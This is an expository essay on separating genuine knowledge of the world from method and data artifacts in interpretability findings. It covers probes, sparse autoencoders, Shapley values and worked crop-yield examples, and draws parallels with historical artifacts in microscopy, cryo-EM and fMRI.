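# Telling true knowledge of the world from artifacts in findings read out of neural networks

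## What a pattern read from a network can turn out to be

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Scientists train such networks to predict how a protein folds, which patients will fall ill or how a text continues. During training, a network may learn patterns that no one has written down, and interpretability researchers try to extract these patterns by examining the network's inner workings. But a pattern they find may come from the way someone gathered the training data, or from the tool the researcher used to examine the network, rather than being a fact about proteins or patients.

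### How a network learns and how researchers read it

A neural network can be trained to predict crop yield from satellite images. Each training example pairs a picture of a field with its harvest in tonnes per hectare. The picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer outputs one number, the predicted yield. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training procedure measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many examples.

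Nobody tells the network to look for soil or irrigation. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, whether it is a clue about the rain or about the camera. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Finding out what a network has learned therefore requires inspecting it.

Researchers look for patterns in a network's activations, the numbers that its units compute while it processes one input. The activations of one layer form a list *h*. A feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of such lists, that responds to some recognisable property of the input. To measure a feature with direction *φ*, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of *φ* and adds up the products, which gives *φ·h*. Directions matter because a single unit often has no one clear meaning.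 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that one unit may respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated.

A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from the activations. A linear probe computes *ŷ = w·h + b*. To probe for soil moisture, a researcher would run pictures of fields that have ground sensors through the finished network, fit *w* and *b* to the sensor readings, and test the probe on other fields. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool under that name and found in its experiments that a linear rule could separate the classes increasingly well in layers closer to the output. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it, as Barez and colleagues warn, and the probe may have detected something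 that merely accompanies the property.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates each list of activations, *h*, as a combination of a few features out of thousands. The approximation is *ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …*, where the *d*'s are learned directions and the *z*'s are their strengths. Nearly all the *z*'s are zero for any one input. Training commonly minimises ‖*h − ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z₁*| + |*z₂*| + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily the second counts relative to the first.

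A probe requires the researcher to name a property beforehand, whereas an SAE produces candidate properties itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is what SAEs are good for. Simpler tools are better at detecting a concept the researcher already has in mind, but they do not supply a list of unforeseen concepts that predict, say, which headlines people click on. An SAE's features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and proposes a description. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label that rests only on such selected examples as weak evidence.

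In an intervention, the experimenter changes something and measures the effect. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one kind, activation patching, with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter records an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum sentence with that activation in place of the corresponding one. If the answer shifts to Paris, the replacement was enough to change it. If nothing happens, the relevant information is elsewhere. In the crop network, one could replace a dry field's "moisture" activation with a wet field's and watch the predicted yield. A rise would show how the activation affects the network's prediction, but finding out how water affects harvests would require watering a field.

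### The network as a microscope

People usually use a predictive network by acting on its output. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an alternative called "microscope AI", based on conversations with Olah. People train a predictive model on a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge to guide their own decisions. Olah contrasted this with Google Translate, which gives its users translations. A microscope would give them the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. Olah has credited Nick Cammarata with the name and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking.

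Microscope AI was first proposed as a safety measure. A model that people only study takes no actions in the world, so it avoids some of the dangers of an AI agent. Hubinger reports that Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and put most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere. That is a serious objection to replacing agents with microscope AI, but a weaker one to using it for science. Amodei points out that AI predicts DNA and protein sequence data increasingly well, while the patterns behind the predictions often give biologists no insight. Those biologists have reason to look inside the model whether or not microscopes can compete with agents.

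Olah had earlier compared visualising networks to looking through a telescope, which teaches us something about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars. He added that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, especially to someone who has seen through a better telescope. This seems too hopeful for patterns read from networks. A scratch is easy to spot when the observer already knows the sky, but the aim here is to find new patterns. There may be no better view to compare these with, so an artifact can be mistaken for knowledge of the world. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because an SAE is a stand-in for the network and may contain features that the network lacks.

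### Three origins of one correlation

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the crop network and finds a feature whose strength correlates with yield at about 0.7 across ten thousand fields.

The feature may track soil moisture. Wet soil looks darker from above and crops need water, so if so, the network has learned a real connection in the world. The feature should then correlate with crop yield again next year and in images from another satellite. It might also teach an agronomist something new, such as how early in the season moisture starts to matter.

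The feature may instead track which camera took the picture. Suppose one satellite photographed the fields of a river valley, where yields average 8 tonnes per hectare, and another photographed an equal number of upland fields, which average 5. Within each region, yields have a standard deviation of 1.5. A feature that is on for the first camera and off for the second carries no information about which fields within a region yield more, yet it correlates with yield at 0.71 across all the fields. This is because the difference between the regions contributes a variance of 1.5² = 2.25 and the scatter within them contributes another 2.25, so the camera accounts for half of the total variance, and the square root of one half is 0.71. Training will favour such a feature, because predicting the average yield for each camera, rather than the overall average, halves the mean squared error from 4.5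 to 2.25.

A correlation like this, which helps prediction in the training data and fails when people collect the data differently, is a shortcut. Region is the confounder behind it, the third factor that influences both the choice of camera and the harvest. The researcher who reports the feature has described the network correctly and would still be wrong about farmland. (For someone auditing the network, the camera feature is itself the discovery. Peng and colleagues list the search for spurious correlations in existing predictive models among the uses of SAEs in the health sciences.)

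A feature that predicts crop yield may also turn up just as clearly in an untrained copy of the network. Random weights contain no knowledge of farming, but units with random weights still respond to colour and texture, and green fields tend to yield more than bare ones. In *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery*, Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020) show how much untrained features can predict. They cut small patches at random out of satellite images, used the patches as filters to compute 8,192 features for each of 100,000 images of the United States, and fitted a linear regression to those features for each of seven outcomes, which did not include crop yield. On images held back for testing, the regressions accounted for 91% of the variance in forest cover and 45% of the variance in average income. A standard deep network trained separately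 for each outcome did better by only 4 percentage points on average.

So an equally good yield feature in an untrained network is unsurprising, and it removes the support for the finding. The pattern may still be true of farmland, since the pictures evidently contain it. But the researcher can no longer claim that the network learned it, so the network's skill at predicting yield is not evidence for the pattern.

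A method artifact is a pattern that the reading method produces and that is absent from the network's learned computation. SAEs supply examples from language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights and found that, in many settings, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as those for trained models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated SAE training on one component of Llama 3 8B with a different random seed, and only 30% of the features reappeared. A feature that doesn't reappear may still be real, since there may be several useful ways to divide up the same activations, but the particular division an SAE finds depends partly on its random seed.

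In some models, the features ranked as most important, which a researcher would choose to write about, are less likely than others to reappear in a second training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activations are so large that up to 99.9% of the variation lies along one direction. An SAE can build that direction from many different combinations of features, and the combination differs between training runs. These features then dominate the importance rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of top features that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This is good evidence that the instability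 came from the method.

### Which check catches which error

Moisture, the camera and a random filter can all produce the same correlation of 0.7, and a single feature may also reflect a mixture of moisture and camera. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases. Microscopists and brain imagers have faced similar problems with their own instruments, and interpretability researchers can learn from their experience. A finding must pass more of the checks when its intended use can tolerate less error.

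| Check, in order | In the crop case | Error that it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Decide whether it concerns the network, the images or farmland | None by itself; it settles which errors would sink the finding |
| Repeat the analysis on a random network | Look for an equally good feature in an untrained copy | Method artifact |
| Test whether the model uses the pattern, and whether its label is right | Change the feature and watch the predicted yield; try rival descriptions against "soil moisture" | Method artifact; a wrong name for a genuine feature |
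| Look for shortcuts and flaws in data collection | Compare fields that the same camera photographed | Shortcut |
| Ask whether the association is a cause | Look for a factor, such as soil type, behind both moisture and yield | Confounder |
| For a text-trained model, separate the world from what people write about it | Needed only if the finding comes from a model trained on farming texts | A common belief that passes for a fact |
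| Compare separately trained models | Train again from other random weights and with other designs | An accident of one training run, though not a shortcut in shared data |
| Control false discoveries | Allow for the thousands of features that the researcher screened | Coincidence |
| Test on data collected elsewhere | Use another country and another satellite | Shortcut peculiar to the original data |
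| Confirm by experiment or proof | Irrigate fields picked at random and weigh the harvest | Shortcuts and confounders that survived the earlier checks |

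## Stating whether the claim is about the model, the data or the world

Suppose the researcher with the yield feature writes that soil moisture drives the network's predictions, and a press officer shortens this to "soil moisture drives harvests". The shorter version changes a claim about the network into one about farmland. A third claim, about the data, is that the wetter fields among the ten thousand in the sample yielded more. The researcher should choose one of these claims before testing anything, because each needs different evidence.

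### Faithful findings and true findings

A finding is faithful if it correctly describes what the network represents or computes. It is true if it correctly describes the world, whatever the network does, and a finding can have either property without the other.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the network** | Features of a protein model mark sites that biologists have annotated | Markers on chest X-rays indicate COVID-19 |
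| **Unfaithful to the network** | Body mass index matters, according to scores for a model that never uses it | One gene regulates another, according to a network's attention scores |

*InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a language model trained on protein sequences. Many features matched entries in Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, and adjusting features steered the model's predictions. When a feature was active without a matching entry, the database was often missing the annotation.

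*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses the X-ray networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied in 2021. The images contained laterality markers, letters that show which side of the body is which. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks relied partly on the markers. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

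A finding can also be wrong about the network but true of the world. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index (BMI). One method of scoring the importance of inputs still gave BMI a high score, because BMI is correlated with inputs the model does use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model relies on BMI, but the mistake wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know whether BMI carries information about mortality, which it does.

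*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Their attention scores measure how heavily a network weighs one gene when it processes another. The scores added no predictive value, and deleting components of the network left its behaviour unchanged, so a regulatory link inferred from a high score would probably describe neither the network's computation nor the cell.

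Oh and Jin argue that even as networks become more accurate and explanations more faithful, a faithful explanation can still fail to be true of the world. Suppose that patients' positioning for an X-ray correlates with their diagnosis in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that reads positioning and a network that reads lungs will then make the same predictions, so we cannot distinguish them by accuracy. A faithful explanation would reveal which network reads positioning, but recognizing that positioning is not part of the disease requires knowledge of patients rather than networks. The two networks would make different predictions for a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Since no such patient turns up, someone has to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike.

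A model can predict a system perfectly without resembling it. An almanac and a simulation of the Earth's rotation can give identical sunrise times, though only the simulation resembles the solar system.

This argument shows that accuracy and faithfulness are not enough, but a faithful finding from an accurate network can still raise the odds of a hypothesis. How much it should raise them depends on how often similar networks have matched the world before, which is again knowledge from outside the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, accordingly treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of precise hypotheses, to be tested without the model where possible.

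### One prediction and two sets of credits

Shapley values, among the most popular scores for inputs, show how easily a claim about the model can pass for one about the data. They come from game theory. Chen and colleagues introduce them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues:

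φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *d* is the number of employees, *v*(*S*) is the profit of group *S*, and the sum runs over all groups without employee *i*. To explain a prediction, we replace employees with inputs, and *v*(*S*) becomes the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the inputs in *S*.

Suppose a model outputs its first input, *f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = *x₁*, where *x₁* is soil moisture and *x₂* is recent rainfall. Both inputs are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the field whose output we want to explain, both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1.

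Interventional Shapley values fill in an unknown input from its overall distribution, ignoring the value of the known input. Observational values, also called conditional values, fill it in from fields that share the known value. If all we know is that rainfall is 1, the expected moisture is 0 under the interventional rule and, if the two inputs are jointly normal, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 under the observational rule.

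| Known inputs | Interventional *v* | Observational *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Moisture only | 1 | 1 |
| Rainfall only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, the formula averages the increase when an input joins first and the increase when it joins second:

- Interventional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- Observational: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

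Interventional values measure how the output would change if someone altered the numbers fed into the model, and altering rainfall would change nothing. Observational values measure how much learning an input's value changes the expected output, which does shift on learning that it has rained a lot. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. An engineer debugging the model wants the interventional values. Someone who suspects a lending model of using a stand-in for race has reason to want the observational ones, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives redlining as the classic case.

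Some researchers disagree with this division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use, because they think observational values conflate association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational values in risk management, because interventional values test the model on combinations that never occur, such as heavy rain on parched soil. Both objections are sound, but each applies only when someone uses one method to answer a question that calls for the other.

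Neither set of values measures how rain affects crops. Rain wets soil, so the interventional 0 is poor evidence that rain does nothing for crops. The observational 0.4 is also poor evidence that rain helps them, because the value would be the same if *x₂* counted frogs, which gather in wet fields, and had the same correlation. As Chen and colleagues point out, the intervention in "interventional" changes only the model's inputs.

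### Measuring the world through a whole model

A researcher who wants to learn about the world can start with a question about it and work towards the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) sets out five steps for doing so. Its example question is what maths grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese.

1. Formalise the question. Here it asks for E[*Y* | *P* = *p*], the average maths grade *Y* among students whose Portuguese grade *P* is *p*.
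2. Show that the optimal predictor could answer it. For squared error, this predictor is *m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], where *X* covers every input, including *P* and, say, study time. Averaging *m* over the students with *P* = *p* gives exactly the answer sought. A question about what would happen if a school raised Portuguese grades would generally fail here, because *m* contains only associations.
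3. Design a property descriptor, a rule *g* that computes an answer from a model's behaviour and gives the right answer for the optimal predictor. Here *g*(*m*) = E[*m*(*X*) | *P* = *p*].
4. Estimate the descriptor by averaging the trained network's predictions over a sample of students with *P* = *p*.
5. Quantify the uncertainty that comes from training the network and from sampling the students.

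An example with invented numbers shows why the third step needs care. Among students with a 12 in Portuguese, suppose the optimal predictor gives 13 in maths to those who study a lot and 9 to the others. Three quarters of these students study a lot, so the answer is 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 9 = 12. A partial dependence plot, a common tool, fixes one input and averages over everyone's values for the rest. If half of all students study a lot, it gives 11, which is the average prediction for all students if each one's Portuguese grade were set to 12 and their study habits stayed the same.

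Write *m̂* for the trained network and *ĝ* for the descriptor estimated from a sample. Two errors separate the estimate from the truth:

- model error = *g*(*m*) − *g*(*m̂*)
- estimation error = *g*(*m̂*) − *ĝ*(*m̂*)

Suppose the network predicts 12 instead of 13 for the students who study a lot. Then *g*(*m̂*) = 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 9 = 11.25, so the model error is 0.75. If 14 of the 20 sampled students study a lot, the estimate is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 9 = 11.1, which adds an estimation error of 0.15.

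In practice nobody can compute these errors exactly, but one can study their size over many repetitions of training and sampling. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, do this for partial dependence. They split the average squared error into three parts:

E[(*g*(*m*) − *ĝ*(*m̂*))²] = bias² + model variance + estimation variance

When the sample is separate from the training data, estimation variance is the average variance of the predictions across students divided by the sample size, so a larger sample reduces it. Model variance is how much *g*(*m̂*) varies between training runs, which a researcher can estimate by retraining. Bias is the gap between the optimal predictor's answer and the average answer across training runs. Separate data is the cleanest choice in theory, but in their simulations Heiß and colleagues found that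 reusing the training data added negligible bias and that the larger sample this allowed mattered more.

Retraining doesn't reveal the bias. If every network predicts one point too few for the students who study a lot, ten networks will all yield estimates close to 11.25, and a confidence interval based on their spread will exclude 12. Such an interval assumes that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its networks average out to the optimal predictor. In general this assumption can't be tested, because nobody has the optimal predictor to compare them with.

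The grades question allows a partial check. Among held-out students with a 12 in Portuguese, the average difference between actual and predicted maths grades estimates the model error. This works only where such students exist, and partial dependence can average over combinations of feature values that no student has.

### Whether a single unit can stand for part of the world

None of the five steps requires interpreting a unit or a weight. In a traditional model, each element stands for something, as *m* stands for mass in Newton's law of gravity. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that neural networks lack this property, so scientists should question the model as a whole. Duede's *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) similarly argues that a network's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world because people assign them that meaning,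 but that there is no good evidence that the units between them generally stand for anything. Duede compares networks to lattice gas models, which reproduce fluid flow using simple rules on a grid. Anyone who took the grid for a detailed picture of a fluid would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben applies these conditions to a well-known project that matched units in image classifiers to labelled regions of pictures. The project counted an overlap of 4% or more as a match, and even the best examples overlapped with the labelled region by only 30%. In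 one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing matched units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

Those who interpret individual features can reply that this evidence comes from neurons, which were the wrong place to look. *InterPLM* found that SAE features separate biological patterns that the model's neurons mix together. For Barez and colleagues, strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept, a test much like Freiesleben's second condition. Hu and colleagues take a middle position and treat the choice between neuron, feature and circuit as a hypothesis to test.

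This reply refutes the claim that nothing inside a network can represent a concept. It does not show that a feature estimates a defined quantity in the world with an error that one can analyse, as a property descriptor does. But a descriptor, like a probe, requires someone to think of the question first, so it is sensible to use a feature to find the question about moisture and then answer it with a descriptor or, better, direct measurements.

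Researchers can also build known structure into the network. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that theoretically motivated constraints can help a network represent its subject. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a network may describe the world, but they point out that the network did not discover the built-in structure, because its builder supplied it.

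### Link uncertainty

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about "link uncertainty". Even a transparent model can have this problem. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. The rules are easy to follow, but they show only how segregation could arise. To show that it did arise this way, researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences, and some limited evidence came years later.

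Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies images of moles, and doctors have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, so link uncertainty is low. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records but did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because routine check-ups include the screening test, a record of the test does little to distinguish one patient from another. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs per person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women, and its developers offered it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But many of the cues it used were grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures, which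 have nothing to do with those hormones.

For Sullivan, opacity is therefore not the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model. This is persuasive when a scientist uses only a network's predictions, but a scientist who reports a feature also has to establish what the feature is, and that depends on the inside of the network. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan has misplaced the uncertainty. Jensen argues that such models are empirically grounded, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the models discover. Both doubts seem warranted for Deep Patient, because a pattern in the records may not hold in another hospital, and one that holds everywhere may still have an unknown cause.

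### A template for the claim

A written claim should state its object, the population it covers, whether it is associational or causal, and what result would refute it. The word "feature" needs particular care, since *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can refer to a neuron, a direction in the activations or an element of an SAE's dictionary. The table gives these four items for the crop network.

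| | About the model | About the data | About the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object** | One SAE feature in a named layer of one trained network | Soil moisture and yield as recorded in the sample | Soil moisture and yield on farmland |
| **Population** | Images like those in the training set | The ten thousand fields | All rain-fed wheat fields in the country over the next five seasons |
| **Associational or causal** | Causal, inside the network: strengthening the feature raises predicted yield | Associational: wetter fields yielded more | Causal: watering a field raises its yield |
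| **What would refute it** | Strengthening the feature leaves predicted yield unchanged | Ground sensors in the sampled fields show no link between moisture and yield | Plots watered at random yield no more than unwatered ones |

The researcher must be able to obtain a result that would refute the claim. Almost no measurement could refute "The feature tracks the general fertility of the land", because the researcher could afterwards count whatever the feature responds to as fertility.

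## How microscopy and brain imaging exposed their own artifacts

Microscopists and brain imagers have published claims that were precise and refutable but described something their instruments had made. Their colleagues often exposed the error by running the same procedure on material that contained nothing to find.

### Globules that came from the lens

Early compound microscopes showed small globules in living tissue. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes* (1983), describes how badly these instruments distorted images. Lens makers polished by rubbing, which produces a spherical surface. A spherical lens focuses rays near its edge at a different point from rays near its centre, so a point on the specimen becomes a smear. Glass also bends red and blue light by different amounts, so a sharp red image lies on top of a blue blur. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of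 histology, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory.

A structure in the tissue should still be visible through a different lens, unlike one the lens produced. Lens makers knew by 1758 that pairing two kinds of glass cancels the colour error for a chosen red and blue. In 1827 Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister examined muscle through lenses Lister had corrected and saw fibres where others had reported rows of globules. But according to Hacking, serious debate over whether the globules were artifacts continued into the 1860s.

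### A face from averaged noise

Better lenses cannot remove an artifact that the software creates. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) takes pictures of protein molecules frozen in ice. A strong electron beam would destroy the molecules, so microscopists use a weak one, and the noise in each image is 10 to 100 times as strong as the signal, according to *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis* (Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues, 2022). Microscopists therefore average thousands of images. The molecules lie in different positions, so the software has to align the images first, often by matching each one to a template, a picture of what the molecule should look like.

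Suppose the images contain no molecules at all. In 2013 the biologist Richard Henderson warned the field about what happens then, an effect known as "Einstein from noise":

1. Take a portrait of Einstein as the template and a large number *M* of images that contain only random noise.
2. For each noise image, slide the template to every possible position. At each position, multiply the two pictures pixel by pixel and add up the products. Keep the position with the highest total.
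3. Shift the noise image so that this position lines up with the original portrait.
4. Average the shifted images.

Without the alignment, the average fades to a uniform grey. With it, Einstein appears.

Each noise image matches the template better in some positions than in others by chance, and the procedure always keeps the best match. Suppose the images have 100 pixels, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, and the squares of the template's pixel values add up to 1, so that a typical value is about 0.1. The match score at each position is then a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the highest of 100 independent scores averages about 2.5. The final picture therefore contains the template at about 2.5 times its original strength, or 0.25 in a typical pixel. Averaging more images makes this artifact clearer, because the template stays at that strength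 while the noise in each pixel falls to about 1/√*M* for *M* images. The noise is 0.1 with 100 images and 0.01 with 10,000, so the template is 2.5 times as strong as the noise in the first case and 25 times as strong in the second.

The result can be recognisable without being an exact copy of the template. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which fixes where the crests lie. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) proved in *Einstein from Noise* that, for the simplest kind of random noise, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of images averaged. The strengths may still differ, but the phases determine edges and contours.

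A weak real signal helps little. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) studied a model with rotations and flattened views of solid objects, which is closer to real cryo-EM. A signal of small amplitude *η* changed the expected result only by an amount of order *η*², as long as the template had at least as many independent dimensions as each observation.

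This problem was central to a dispute in 2013, when Youdong Mao and colleagues published a structure for the HIV trimer, the protein the virus uses to attach to human cells. Critics questioned whether the images contained any molecules. One of them, Marin van Heel, titled a reply "Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise". Mao's group defended the structure.

### Two halves kept apart

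In practice, the template changes as the work proceeds. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) explains that the software aligns the images to the current map of the molecule, combines them into a new map and repeats. Chance features of the noise enter the map and bias the next alignment towards reproducing them. After enough rounds, they become fixed in the map alongside the real structure.

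To expose such features, microscopists split the images into two halves at the start and build a map from each half with its own reference. They then compare the finished maps using the Fourier shell correlation (FSC), which measures agreement at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means only noise is left. Noise built into one map should not appear in the other, so the maps should stop agreeing at the level of detail where the real signal runs out.

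The two halves of the data have to stay separate for the whole analysis. Nikolaus Grigorieff had shown that with noisy enough images, aligning both halves to one reference makes overfitting unavoidable. Chen, McMullan and colleagues complained that the field had known the remedy for at least 12 years, yet people still commonly refined all the images together and split them only at the end. They did this partly for the legitimate reason that half the data gives a less accurate map, and partly because overfitting makes a result look better to referees and funders.

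They added a test that works with any software. The experimenter replaces the fine detail in the original images with noise of the same strength and reruns the entire analysis. Any agreement between the half-maps at that level of detail must then come from the procedure. If the agreement is FSCₜ with the real data and FSCₙ with the substituted noise, the estimate of genuine agreement is

FSC_true = (FSCₜ − FSCₙ) / (1 − FSCₙ)

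so values of 0.6 and 0.2 leave 0.5. The test does not detect bias that remains from the starting model.

Independent halves also don't help if an earlier step has biased both of them. Before alignment, software picks out the patches of each picture that seem to contain a molecule. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, ran this step on pure noise. They split the noise into two halves, picked 100,000 patches from each and built a map from each set. The two maps agreed strongly when the patches were picked by template or by Topaz, a popular neural network, but agreement was close to zero when they were picked at random. The noise in the two halves was independent, but the same picker had selected from both. They also trained Topaz on pictures of ribosomes and used it on noisy pictures of a different molecule, and the resulting map had ribosome-like features.

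### Brain activity in a dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in many thousands of small blocks called voxels. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, counting only groups of at least three adjacent voxels with *p* < 0.001. An 81 mm³ cluster in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column passed.

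A typical fMRI volume has 130,000 voxels. At a threshold of 0.001, about 130 of them would pass by chance even if none contained a real signal. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Yet 67 of 260 fMRI studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had made no such correction.

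The fish scan showed that an uncorrected analysis can find activity in noise, but measuring how often a corrected analysis does so requires many scans with no task effect to find. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them about three million times as if the people had been performing tasks. Common cluster corrections should have produced false positives in 5% of analyses, but they produced them in up to 70%. The main cause was that the software made an assumption about how the similarity between voxels falls off with distance that was wrong for real scans. Researchers who relied on the corrections without testing them on scans like these would not have known that the error rate could be so high.

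### Agreement between instruments, and what they share

A structure can pass a test on empty data and still be an artifact. Hacking argues that better evidence comes from seeing the same structure with instruments that work by different physical processes. His example is the small dots that an electron microscope showed in blood platelets. To find out whether the microscope had produced them, Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places. Skaer had expected to prove that they were artifacts, but he gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the pictures. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically, so Hacking says it would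 be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

Hacking also emphasizes intervention. A biologist who pushes a glass needle through a cell wall and watches fluid come out of the needle's tip has better reason to believe in the cell than someone who only looks. He considers theory less important. Scientists kept trusting the pictures from the field emission microscope even after they learned that these showed diffraction and not, as they had thought, shadows of molecules.

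Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, objects that we can't check a microscope the way we can check a telescope. Someone could travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but nobody can shrink to the size of a cell. Hacking replies with the lettered grid. Its makers draw it large in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result, and almost any kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew. This is a good reply about the optics, but a metal grid needs none of the slicing and staining that can damage a cell. The platelet experiment has the same limit. It used the same slices in both microscopes, so it rules out the electron beam as the source of the dots, but not the slicing.

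Specimen preparation misled microscopists about the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane they saw in electron micrographs of certain bacteria. For some 15 years, specimens prepared in various ways seemed to confirm that it existed. But when microscopists froze bacteria rapidly, without chemical fixatives, they saw few mesosomes or none, and researchers concluded that preparation had created them.

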